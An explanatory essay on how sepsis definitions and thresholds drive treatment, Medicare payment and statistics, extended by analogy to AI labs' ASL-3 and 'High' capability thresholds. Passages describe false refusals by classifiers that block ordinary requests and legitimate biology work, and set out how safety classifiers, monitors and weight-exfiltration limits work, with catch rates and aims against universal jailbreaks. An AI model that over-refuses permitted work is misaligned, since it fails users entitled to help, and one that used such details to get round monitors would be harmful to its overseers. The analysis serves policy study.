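The 1991 conference wrote its definitions to settle what doctors meant by sepsis and to help researchers choose patients for trials. Within 25 years, much the same criteria helped determine which patients US hospitals were expected to treat within three hours. They later affected how much Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, paid those hospitals.

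### Six hours in Detroit

The change began with a single trial, reported in *Early goal-directed therapy in the treatment of severe sepsis and septic shock* (Rivers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2001), which enrolled 263 patients in a Detroit hospital's emergency department. Patients qualified if they had two SIRS signs, an infection and evidence that too little blood was reaching their organs. According to ClinCalc's *Rivers 2001 Brief Summary* (2013), that evidence was either a systolic blood pressure below 90 despite a large dose of fluid, or a lactate above 4.

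Doctors gave 133 of these patients standard care. The other 130 had six hours of "early goal-directed therapy", in which doctors worked towards a series of targets. Ramzy (2026), in *Effect of Sepsis Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance and Implementation on Mortality*, and Washington University in St. Louis' *Critical Review Form* (2018) describe the steps:

1. Give fluid until the pressure in the large veins near the heart reaches 8 to 12 millimetres of mercury.
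2. Give vasopressors if the average arterial pressure is still below 65.
3. Measure the oxygen in blood returning to the heart. If its saturation is below 70%, the tissues are probably short of oxygen, so transfuse red cells until they make up at least 30% of the blood's volume.
4. If the saturation is still below 70%, give dobutamine, a drug that makes the heart pump harder.

Of the patients given standard care, 46.5% died in hospital, compared with 30.5% of those on the protocol. If that difference were real and held for other patients, the protocol would save one life for about every six patients treated.

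The result called for caution because the trial took place in one hospital and the emergency staff knew which patients were on the protocol. The Bottom Line's *Rivers* also reports that the researchers had planned for about 260 patients, enough to detect a fall in mortality of 15 percentage points. Few treatments in intensive care have an effect that large, and a small trial that finds one tends to overstate it. The design also couldn't show which of the four steps had helped.

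Three much larger trials later compared the protocol with usual care, using similar entry criteria. ProCESS took place in the United States, ARISE mostly in Australia and New Zealand, and ProMISe in England.

| Trial | Published | Patients | Died on the protocol | Died with usual care | Deaths counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | 2001 | 263 | 30.5% | 46.5% | In hospital |
| ProCESS | 2014 | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% | Within 60 days |
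| ARISE | 2014 | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% | Within 90 days |
| ProMISe | 2015 | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% | Within 90 days |

None of the later trials found an advantage for the protocol. (ProCESS also had a third group on a simpler protocol, of whom 18.2% died.) But usual care had changed by then, partly because of the Detroit result, and doctors were giving antibiotics and fluid early to patients in both groups. The trials are good evidence that the vein pressures, transfusions and dobutamine add nothing to prompt ordinary care. They did not test whether promptness itself helps, because no group was deliberately treated slowly.

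Patients who met the entry criteria also had very different risks of death. With usual care, nearly half of those in Detroit died, compared with fewer than a fifth in ProCESS and ARISE, even though those two trials counted deaths over a longer period. A rule that attaches one treatment to such criteria will do more good in some hospitals and decades than in others.

### Bundles and a drug company

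The protocol entered routine care long before the larger trials were finished. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort by intensive care societies, formed in 2002 and published treatment guidelines in 2004. *Assessment of implementation methods in sepsis* explains that guidelines alone seldom change what doctors do. The campaign and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement therefore turned the recommendations into "bundles", short lists of steps with a deadline. The first bundles had deadlines of 6 and 24 hours and included the Detroit targets. Later versions shortened the deadlines to 3 and 6 hours, and then to 1 hour.

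*Completion of the 1-Hour Sepsis Bundle on 90-Day Mortality in Adult Patients* lists five parts of the 2018 one-hour bundle: measuring lactate, taking blood cultures, giving broad-spectrum antibiotics (which kill many kinds of bacteria), giving fluid, and using vasopressors to keep the average arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or more. Studies of hospitals that completed the bundle have had mixed results.

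In 2006 Peter Eichacker, Charles Natanson and Robert Danner, of the US National Institutes of Health, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the drug company Eli Lilly had provided more than 90% of the campaign's early funding. Lilly sold Xigris, an expensive sepsis drug whose sales had disappointed the company, and the 24-hour bundle included having a hospital policy on its use. The campaign's leaders replied that sponsors had no part in writing the guidelines. Lilly withdrew Xigris in 2011, after it did not reduce deaths in a new trial.

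The dispute is a poor argument against most of the bundle, such as blood cultures and fluid, because no company had much to gain from those steps. But it does show that companies have more to gain from influencing a definition once it leads to a treatment. A company may get a better trial by influencing a definition used only in research, but it may gain every hospital as a customer if it influences a bundle.

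### New York's rules

In 2012 Rory Staunton, a 12-year-old from New York, died of septic shock after an emergency department had sent him home. The state responded in 2013 with rules known as Rory's Regulations. They require every hospital to have a protocol for recognising and treating sepsis, and to report how well it follows the protocol and what happens to its patients.

In a 2019 study of about a million hospital admissions, Jeremy Kahn and colleagues compared New York with four states that had no such rules. Deaths among sepsis patients fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% elsewhere. After adjusting for differences between patients and for earlier trends, they estimated that mortality in New York had become 3.2 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been.

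This is some of the best evidence that a legal trigger can save lives, because the other states show roughly what would have happened without one. But Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, point out that reported sepsis cases in New York also rose substantially. Some of the extra cases were probably milder, which may account for part of the fall in the death rate. They also note that, besides setting deadlines, New York ran education campaigns and published hospitals' results.

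### SEP-1

In October 2015 Medicare introduced a national measure, SEP-1, which still uses the older criteria for sepsis. Within three hours of "time zero", hospitals must measure lactate, take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Patients with low blood pressure or a lactate of 4 or more must also get 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, which is 2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. Within six hours, hospitals must repeat the lactate test if the first result was raised, and for patients in shock they must start vasopressors and record a second examination.

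Time zero is the moment when a patient's record first contains a suspected infection, SIRS signs and a failing organ within six hours of each other. People reading the same record often disagree about when time zero was. *Keeping It Simple in Sepsis Measures* estimates that a hospital may have to collect more than 50 pieces of information about a single patient. It also describes how Medicare added simpler checks to the measure after the three large trials, such as examining the skin and pulse.

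SEP-1 had a large effect on testing. Rhee and colleagues studied 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 US hospitals, from two years before the measure began to two years after. The share who had a lactate test within a day of arrival rose from 55.1% at the start of the study to 76.7% at the end, with a jump when SEP-1 began. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics also rose, but it was already rising before SEP-1, and the measure did not clearly speed it up. The share of patients who died in hospital or left for a hospice was 20.3% before SEP-1 and 20.4% after.

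Deaths in hospital fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, but more patients were dying elsewhere. Discharges to hospices rose from 6.3% to 7.2%, which offset the fall.

The main statistical estimate is less precise than those figures suggest. It is compatible with an immediate fall in mortality from 20% to about 15%, or a rise to about 24%, though a simpler model also showed no significant change. The records end in 2017, before Medicare published hospitals' scores or linked them to payment, so the study tested only the effect of a duty to report. Ian Barbash and colleagues studied 54,225 visits to 11 Pittsburgh-area hospitals and got a similar result. According to Physician's Weekly, they found that SEP-1 raised lactate testing within three hours by 23.7 percentage points but did not improve patients' outcomes.

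The evidence in favour of SEP-1 comes mostly from comparing patients whose care met the measure with those whose care did not. In CHEST Physician (2022), Steven Simpson, a sepsis specialist, cites Medicare's own analysis, in which 22.2% of patients whose care complied died, compared with 26.3% of the others. If the care caused the whole difference, full compliance would save 14,000 to 15,000 people a year.

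That assumption is doubtful. Suppose a man arrives confused, without a fever, and his doctors first suspect a stroke. He gets antibiotics after five hours, so his care fails the measure. He is also more likely to die than a feverish woman with obvious pneumonia, whatever his doctors do. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* examined detailed records of 590 patients and found that, among other differences, those whose care failed the measure were older, had more chronic illness and were more often in shock. Once the researchers adjusted for these differences, the apparent benefit of compliance disappeared.

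Ford (2025) reviewed 17 observational studies in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*. According to epocrates's summary, 5 of the 12 studies of compliance found significantly fewer deaths. So did 1 of the 5 studies of the measure's introduction, but it did not account for mortality already changing. MIMS's *Does SEP-1 increase sepsis mortality?* reports that none of the 17 studies had a low risk of bias.

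SEP-1 most likely made hospitals test more and had little effect on deaths, at least in its first years. Simpson's best argument is that many hospitals had no plan for sepsis before SEP-1. He used to receive patients in intensive care who had met the criteria a day or two earlier without anyone noticing. A national before-and-after study could miss the benefit of noticing sepsis sooner if hospitals had begun to improve before 2015.

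### Payment and the medical record

At first, Medicare penalised hospitals only for failing to report their SEP-1 results. In 2023 it decided to add the measure to its Value-Based Purchasing programme, which holds back 2% of hospitals' basic payments and redistributes the money according to their scores on several measures. The same year, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and five other professional societies asked Medicare to retire SEP-1 and judge hospitals by patients' outcomes instead. Simpson had already objected that someone would then have to decide how low a hospital's death rate should be.

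SEP-1 was still in force and affecting payment in August 2026, according to Ramzy. Medicare's new rule for the coming year adds the kind of outcome measure the critics wanted, but to a different programme. Medicare will count how many sepsis patients have to return to hospital. The AHA, which represents US hospitals, says Medicare will wait an extra year before letting this count affect payments.

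When payment depends on a diagnosis, hospitals have a reason to look at how they record it. Medicare generally pays more for a stay with sepsis than for one with ordinary pneumonia, so a doctor who is unsure has a financial reason to write "sepsis". Hospitals can also record more sepsis without anyone lying. They can train staff to look for signs they used to ignore, and the criteria are loose enough that many patients with an infection will meet them.

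This distorts the statistics. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients a year, of whom 25 die. After a training campaign, it also records 50 patients with milder sepsis, of whom 3 die. Its sepsis death rate falls from 25% to 18.7%, even though 28 such patients died the year before too, 3 of them without being recorded as having sepsis.

More testing has the same effect. A lactate above 2 counts as a sign of organ failure under SEP-1, and hospitals can find it only in patients they test. Rhee and colleagues therefore left lactate out of their criteria. They also applied fixed criteria to every patient's measurements instead of using the diagnoses hospitals recorded, so that the group they studied would not change with hospitals' habits.

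Becker's notes that Medicare's public SEP-1 figures show whether hospitals complied but not whether patients survived, and that a low score may reflect a hospital's patients as much as its care. A hospital with many elderly patients with complicated cases could lose money for treating them.

### When to give antibiotics

Both kinds of mistake can kill. *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients* lists hazards of unnecessary antibiotics, including kidney damage, allergic reactions, a dangerous bowel infection called *Clostridioides difficile*, and the spread of resistant bacteria, which harms people who never took the drugs. Marschner warns that a failing heart or a blocked vessel may look like sepsis, and that fluids and antibiotics are harmful in such cases. A doctor who has settled on sepsis may also stop looking for the real cause.

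Missing a case delays treatment. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* cites research in which each hour's delay in completing a bundle was associated with a 4% relative increase in mortality, for example from 20% to 20.8%. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis* studied 29,647 patients and also found fewer deaths within 30 days among those who got timely antibiotics. As with SEP-1, researchers can adjust for differences between patients but can't be sure they have found them all, and no one could ethically delay treatment at random to test its effect.

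Decision theorists have a simple rule for weighing the two. Let p be the probability that the patient has sepsis. Let B be the benefit of treating at once, rather than after more tests, if the patient does have it, and H the harm of treating at once if the patient doesn't. Immediate treatment is better on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (B + H)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that needless antibiotics add 0.2 percentage points to a patient's risk of death. In septic shock, immediate treatment might lower the risk by 5 points, so a doctor should treat if the probability of sepsis is above 0.2 / 5.2, or about 4%. Without shock, the benefit might be only 0.5 points, and the cut-off rises to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. A patient with a 20% chance of sepsis should have antibiotics at once if in shock, and more tests first if not.

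The 2026 guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign follow this pattern without using the formula. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* and another review, *Sepsis*, give the deadlines:

| How certain is sepsis? | With shock | Without shock |
|---|---|---|
| Definite or probable | Antibiotics within 1 hour | Antibiotics within 1 hour |
| Possible | Antibiotics within 1 hour | Investigate quickly, then give antibiotics within 3 hours if still concerned |

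Only one of the four groups gets extra time, but it is probably large, because doctors seldom have proof of an infection at the start. Simpson would put less weight on shock. He thinks the link between early antibiotics and survival is quite strong in patients without shock, and about ten times as many patients arrive with sepsis but no shock. With the invented benefits above, immediately treating 1,000 patients in shock would save 50 lives, and so would immediately treating 10,000 without shock. The disagreement is about B, which nobody has measured well.

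### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In 2025, AI developers faced the same choice between acting on suspicion and waiting for tests. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first model it had released with them. The company had not established that the model had reached its weapons threshold, which then covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

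Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also said that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. The company concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for the safeguards. Under its policy, a model needed the stronger protections unless Anthropic had found it to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same period, stayed under the older protections.

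The most visible safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' messages and Claude's answers and block dangerous ones in real time. To train them, Anthropic described three kinds of use (prohibited, permissible but relevant to weapons, and clearly harmless) and had a model generate examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Making a weapon would take many questions over a long period, so the classifiers were mainly meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, rather than to block single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin.

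Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights. *Activating ASL3 protections* mentions more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access. Another control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. If the weights took up 1 terabyte and the limit were 5 gigabytes an hour (both invented figures), a thief would need more than eight days to copy them, which would give the company time to notice.

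Anthropic calls false positives from its classifiers "inevitable" and describes the extra computing they need as moderate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that an earlier version increased computing by 23.7% and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million such requests. Anthropic offers vetted organisations, such as those doing legitimate biology, exemptions from some of the blocking.

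### OpenAI's first "High" model

Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer for its users, as having reached its High threshold in biology and chemistry. It was the company's first product with that classification, according to Fortune (2025). Like Anthropic, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do what the threshold describes.

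OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed test results. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. It was better than the other models at correcting laboratory protocols but still scored below the typical expert. Its most impressive results were in searching the literature. On ten very hard questions that required this skill, chosen by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the agent answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Seven outside experts judged its knowledge to be close to a specialist's, but found errors that could set someone with some experience back by months.

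None of this shows that a model crossed the threshold. OpenAI argued that its previous models had already been close to it, and that several small improvements could together take a model across even if each looked minor. This is a sensible way to handle a moving baseline.

The classification triggered several safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers on hazardous biology that also has peaceful uses. One automated monitor flags conversations about biology, and a second, slower one checks whether an answer is safe to show. The company can also ban users and, in extreme cases, inform the police.

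OpenAI reported that, on a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. So for every 100 dangerous examples, it missed about 16 and flagged about 46 harmless ones. OpenAI says it chose to catch as much as possible, even though this sometimes blocks safe uses. Someone working on a vaccine may need the kind of detail that the system withholds, and would have to apply for the less restricted version that OpenAI was preparing for vetted users.

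Acting on suspicion seems reasonable for both antibiotics and AI safeguards. If a missed case could mean thousands of deaths, and a false alarm means some extra computing and some frustrated biologists, then by the rule for antibiotics even a small probability that a model is dangerous justifies the safeguards. The same reasoning would not automatically justify withholding the model altogether, which has far greater downsides.

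Treating a threshold as reached also has the drawback of making it less urgent to find out whether the model has reached it. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeats almost exactly the wording about having no definitive evidence, and by August 2026 the company was treating new models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*. Once the safeguards exist, applying them to the next model is fairly easy, but the argument that the product is safe then depends on the safeguards working. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI system for which this was true. The argument for earlier systems could rely on the model being unable to do much harm.

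### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to its threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the computing cut-off, or will pass it. Every provider of a general-purpose model already has to document it, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

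- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce any systemic risks it poses in the EU
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Most of these duties require providers to gather more information. The Act does not prescribe classifiers or a limit on how fast data can leave a company, and a provider that finds little risk needs to do little to reduce it. A false alarm therefore leads to some testing, security work and paperwork, which large developers can handle. This makes a crude cut-off easier to defend than in SEP-1, where doubtful signs lead directly to drugs and litres of fluid.

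Under the EU's Code of Practice, the deadline for a first report depends on the type of incident. Signatories have 2 days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health.

### One response or several

A case passes SEP-1 only if the hospital completes every required step. Missing one of six steps counts the same as missing all six, so a low score may mean dangerous neglect or a single late lactate test. If a hospital completed each of six steps for 90% of patients, and its lapses were unrelated, only 53% of patients would get all six. That is close to the real average of about 49% that *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports. Results were worse in the first two years, when *Compliance with the national SEP-1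 quality measure* (2018) found that only 281 of 851 cases (33%) passed at seven hospitals.

A fixed response also means that different patients get the same treatment. Two litres of fluid may help one patient with low blood pressure but harm another who also has a weak heart. Medicare lets doctors give less if they record the reason, but writing it down takes time, and the hospital loses credit if someone forgets.

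The AI companies apply different restrictions to different requests under a single "High" rating. OpenAI's monitors distinguish three kinds of request: help with weapons, which no one may get; hazardous but useful biology, which vetted users may get in detail; and general science, which is open to everyone. Reaching the threshold turns the system on, and the system then responds according to the request. A false alarm therefore does little harm to most users, much as antibiotic guidelines spare some patients a drug they do not need.

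A weakness of graded rules, though, is that someone has to choose the grade. A doctor decides whether sepsis is "possible" or "probable", and a company decides which biology is too hazardous. An inspector can much more easily check whether a patient had antibiotics within three hours than whether the doctor was right to wait. A fixed rule is therefore more attractive when the people applying it have a reason to bias their judgement.

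Financial incentives push hospitals towards false alarms and AI companies towards missed cases. Under SEP-1, a hospital risks losing much more money by failing to treat someone who meets the criteria than by treating someone who didn't need it. An AI company usually loses money by adding safeguards, because they require extra computing and turn away customers. Graded responses would correct the bias in hospitals, but might make the bias in AI companies worse unless outsiders could check the grading.

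The safeguards also differ in how easily a company can correct a mistake. Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, just as a doctor can stop antibiotics when tests find no infection. A company can also tighten a classifier that turns out to be too weak, often within days. But once someone has stolen a model's weights, no later safeguard will get them back. A company therefore has more reason to put strong security in place early, while the evidence is still doubtful, than to apply the strictest possible filter to every biology question.

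## Testing a threshold that changes the outcomes it is judged by

Once doctors treat the patients above a cut-off, some who would have died survive. The cut-off then predicts hospital deaths less well than before, although neither the cut-off nor the disease has changed.

Suppose a score puts 200 of 1,000 infected patients above its threshold. Without treatment, 40% of those 200 would die, compared with 5% of the 800 below it. The table uses these invented figures to show how treating the 200 affects the score's apparent accuracy.

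| Treatment for the 200 above the line | Deaths above the line | Deaths below the line | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40 | 0.77 |
| Halves their risk | 40 | 40 | 0.66 |
| Cuts their risk to 5% | 10 | 40 | 0.50 |

In the last row, doctors have saved 70 lives and the score looks no better than guessing. If a hospital dropped the score for this reason, the next 70 patients like these could die.

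*Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) simulated this problem and tested ways to correct for it. Leaving out the treated patients works only if doctors chose whom to treat at random. Otherwise, researchers can give extra weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. An untreated patient who had a 75% chance of being treated counts as 1 / (1 − 0.75), or four people. Weighting gives wrong answers if doctors' choices depended on something nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient looked. It also fails if doctors follow a guideline to treat everyone above a threshold, because there are then no untreated patients above it to weight. This makes a threshold harder to test the more closely hospitals follow it.

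A prediction model's accuracy can fall because treatment helped patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) considers a simplified setting with two groups of patients, in which doctors who used to treat nobody start treating the high-risk group. In this setting, a fall in the model's AUROC means the treatment helped, and a rise means it did harm.

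They also describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients who a model predicts will live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would help most. Those patients die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model appears more accurate than it did before the hospital used it.

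### SIRS and the Detroit protocol

Makam and Nguyen made a similar argument about the SIRS criteria in their 2016 letter, and called it their most important point. SIRS had predicted deaths less well than SOFA. But doctors at the time were using SIRS to decide who should get early goal-directed therapy, the Detroit protocol. If the protocol had saved some of those patients, SIRS would have looked like a worse predictor than it was.

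Seymour and Angus replied that more than half of the patients were outside the emergency department when their infection began, and that not all of the hospitals had adopted such a protocol. They added that fewer than 5% of patients met the protocol's requirement of two SIRS signs plus evidence of poor circulation.

Although five per cent is a low share, it amounts to about 7,400 of the 148,907 patients. If all of them had received the protocol, and it had worked as well as it seemed to in Detroit, it would have prevented about 1,200 deaths. Only 6,347 patients in the study died, so preventing that many deaths could have noticeably distorted the results. A better reason to doubt the argument than the low percentage is that three later trials found no advantage for the protocol over usual care. Makam and Nguyen cited one of those trials, ProMISe, as evidence of the benefit.

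Their broader concern, that treatment changed the outcomes used to judge the scores, is harder to dismiss. Every patient whom Seymour and colleagues studied had received antibiotics. Doctors may have treated patients with a fever and a fast pulse sooner than others, and if that prevented deaths, it would have made SIRS look like a worse predictor. But they presumably also hurried when a patient was confused or had low blood pressure, which would have made qSOFA and SOFA look worse too, and nobody knows which score this affected most.

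SOFA may also have performed better because it gives points for treatment. A patient on a high dose of noradrenaline scores 4, the maximum for the circulation, so the score partly reflects a doctor's judgement that the patient is very ill.

Laboratory tests can have the same problem. Seymour and colleagues used only records from Kaiser Permanente, a health system in northern California that encouraged frequent lactate testing, to test whether adding lactate would improve qSOFA. Kaiser had measured lactate in 57% of suspected infections, compared with less than 10% in the other sets of records. Where doctors test only the patients who worry them, the fact that a patient was tested is itself a sign that a doctor was worried.

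### Silent alerts in Saudi Arabia

Makam and Nguyen wanted researchers to follow new patients forward in time, which they thought would remove the bias. That would not be enough, because doctors would still treat the patients. In the other letter, Gerdin and Baker asked for a trial of whether using qSOFA improves patients' outcomes, which would be more useful.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial, which covered 60,055 patients on 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals from 2019 to 2021. Software calculated every patient's qSOFA score, but at first it recorded alerts without showing them to staff. Every two months, five more wards, chosen at random, began receiving the alerts. According to NEJM Journal Watch, when a patient on those wards scored two or more, the software alerted the patient's nurse and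 doctor, who had to acknowledge the alert.

After an alert, patients on the wards that could see it were 1.3 times as likely to have a lactate test within 12 hours and more than twice as likely to have fluids ordered. Their adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower, with a plausible range from 7% to 23%. (This comparison covers all patients on the wards, including those who never triggered an alert.)

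Arabi and colleagues avoided the problem in the invented example by comparing deaths with and without visible alerts, so they did not need qSOFA to predict death well. If the alerts had worked so well that flagged patients died no more often than others, the trial would have shown the alerts to be a success.

Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticizes the published conclusion for not discussing how small the absolute benefit was or mentioning that the benefit concerns only deaths in hospital. For example, a 15% relative reduction would lower a 4% risk of death to 3.4%, saving six people in every 1,000. The trial ran through the Covid-19 pandemic, and more wards could see the alerts in later months, so Arabi and colleagues had to separate the effect of the alerts from everything else that changed over time.

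The trial also doesn't settle the 2016 dispute. It compared qSOFA alerts with no alerts, so it can't show whether SIRS alerts would have done as well, or whether the alert should come at a score of one or three. To find out, researchers would have to assign different scores or cut-offs to different wards, and would probably need many more patients because the differences would be smaller.

### The same patients under a new name

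Changing a definition changes the death rates used to judge that definition, even when treatment stays the same. The Sepsis-3 paper (Singer et al.) reports, for example, that 8,051 patients in the Kaiser records had low blood pressure, were on vasopressors and had a lactate above 2, and that 35% of them died. Another 3,094 had low blood pressure without the raised lactate, and 18.8% of them died.

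If doctors count both groups as septic shock, about 3,400 of 11,145 patients died, or 31%. Under the 2016 criteria, only the first group counts, and the death rate is 35%. A hospital that switched to the 2016 criteria would seem to have become worse at treating shock, even if its care had not changed.

The 3,094 patients still have sepsis, so they stay in the statistics. Suppose another 40,000 patients had sepsis without shock under both rules, and 8% of them died.

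| | Patients in shock | Died | Patients with sepsis but no shock | Died | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised lactate not required | 11,145 | 31% | 40,000 | 8.0% | About 6,600 |
| Raised lactate required | 8,051 | 35% | 43,094 | 8.8% | About 6,600 |

Both death rates rise even though no more patients have died. This happens whenever the patients who move have a death rate between those of the two groups, because they were the healthier members of the shock group and are among the sicker members of the other. Statisticians call it the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a comedian's joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California had raised the average intelligence of both states. It can also make a hospital's results look better when the hospital starts recording milder cases. *The German Quality Network Sepsis*, a plan for evaluating a programme to reduce sepsis deaths, therefore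 includes an adjustment for how ill patients were.

Vasques, Duscio and colleagues (2018), in *Septic shock-3 vs 2*, found the same pattern in real patients when they applied both definitions to an Italian trial of albumin, a blood protein that doctors can give along with fluid. The lactate rule reclassified 377 of the 1,098 patients with shock as not having it. This raised 90-day mortality from 46.7% to 51.9% in the group with shock, and by less than a percentage point in the group without it.

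The change also affected how strong the evidence for albumin looked. Under the old definition, 43.5% of shock patients given albumin died, compared with 49.9% of the others, a difference that just reached statistical significance. Under the new one, the figures were 48.7% and 54.9%. The difference was almost as large, but with a third fewer patients it could more easily have been due to chance. Vasques and colleagues warn against reading much into either result, because the analysis was unplanned and the trial as a whole had found no survival benefit. They also estimate that a new trial would take about 12 years under the new definition, compared with 8 under the old one, because fewer patients would qualify.

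### How many people get sepsis?

National statistics depend on who does the counting as well as on the definition. In the United States, researchers long relied on diagnosis codes that hospitals enter on their bills. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) compared these codes with a fixed clinical rule. A patient had sepsis under the rule if the records showed a blood culture, usually at least four days of antibiotics, and a failing organ.

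| Yearly change, 2009–2014 | Billing codes | Clinical records |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hospital patients with sepsis | +10.3% | +0.6% (not significant) |
| Deaths in hospital among sepsis patients | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| Deaths in hospital or discharges to a hospice | −4.5% | −1.3% (not significant) |

Over five years, a rise of 10.3% a year adds up to about 63%, while a rise of 0.6% a year adds up to about 3%. A health official who used the billing codes would have seen a growing epidemic and rapidly improving care, but the clinical records show little sign of either.

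The clinical rule is probably the better guide. Doctors reviewed a sample of 510 records using the Sepsis-3 criteria. By their judgment, the rule found about 70% of the true cases, while the codes found only 32%. *Sepsis in silico* adds that sepsis codes became more common in the US while codes for the infections that typically cause sepsis stayed level or declined. If many more people had been developing sepsis, those infections would probably have become more common too.

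In England, hospital admissions with sepsis as the main coded diagnosis rose from 27.9 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 210.4 in 2023, according to *Rising rates of sepsis in England*. An ageing population can explain some of this rise, but sepsis itself is unlikely to have become seven and a half times as common.

### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals have tried to catch sepsis earlier with AI models that learn from past records. To train these models, developers use a definition of sepsis to label which patients had it. The influenza patient described earlier would be labeled as having sepsis under Sepsis-1 but not under Sepsis-3. A model trained on Sepsis-1 labels would seem to make more mistakes when tested on Sepsis-3 labels. If the definition includes lactate, a patient's label may also depend on whether a doctor ordered a lactate test.

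One of the most widely used sepsis prediction models in US hospitals came from Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software. It used each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the University of Michigan's hospital alerted staff when the score reached 6. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays there between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis.

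| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treating an infection. The doctor would learn nothing new from an alert at that point. Before the doctors acted, the model predicted sepsis no better than guessing.

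The Epic model also had less information early in a stay, which could explain some of the drop. To check, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that left out doctors' orders and used vital signs, nurses' assessments and the patient's history. When they excluded predictions made after treatment began, the simple model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a smaller drop than the Epic model's, from 0.62 to 0.47. So the lack of early information probably explains much of the Epic model's decline, and that model's reliance on doctors' actions probably explains some of the rest.

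These figures describe one hospital and an old version of one product, so they should not be used to judge current models. But the same method can test any current model, and it is demanding because it counts only predictions made before anyone has acted. Even a model that passed might not help patients, and finding out whether it does would take a trial like the Saudi one.

Newer AI systems can also improve a hospital's SEP-1 results without an evident effect on patients. In a randomised trial, a language model read medical records and gave staff rapid feedback on their compliance with SEP-1. Compliance improved, most for the large dose of fluid, a step that hospitals often fail because of poor documentation. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

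### Quiet years after a safeguard

AI safety thresholds have the same problem, but more severely. Suppose a company decides that a model has reached its biological weapons threshold and adds filters, and three years pass without an attack. The filters may have prevented one, the model may never have been able to help an attacker enough, or nobody may have tried. The absence of attacks is consistent with all three explanations.

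The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues concern medical predictions, but the same problem seems to apply to AI safety thresholds. If dangerous models get safeguards and the safeguards work, those models will cause no more harm than others, and the threshold will look useless. A critic could then cite the lack of harm as a reason to remove the safeguards.

Statistical correction is unlikely to help, because a company that follows its own policy safeguards every model above the threshold. Models with downloadable weights come closest to an untreated group, since users can remove their safeguards. But their capabilities differ from those of the leading closed models, and people planning an attack may seek them out. Comparing the two groups would be like comparing treated and untreated patients without knowing how ill they were.

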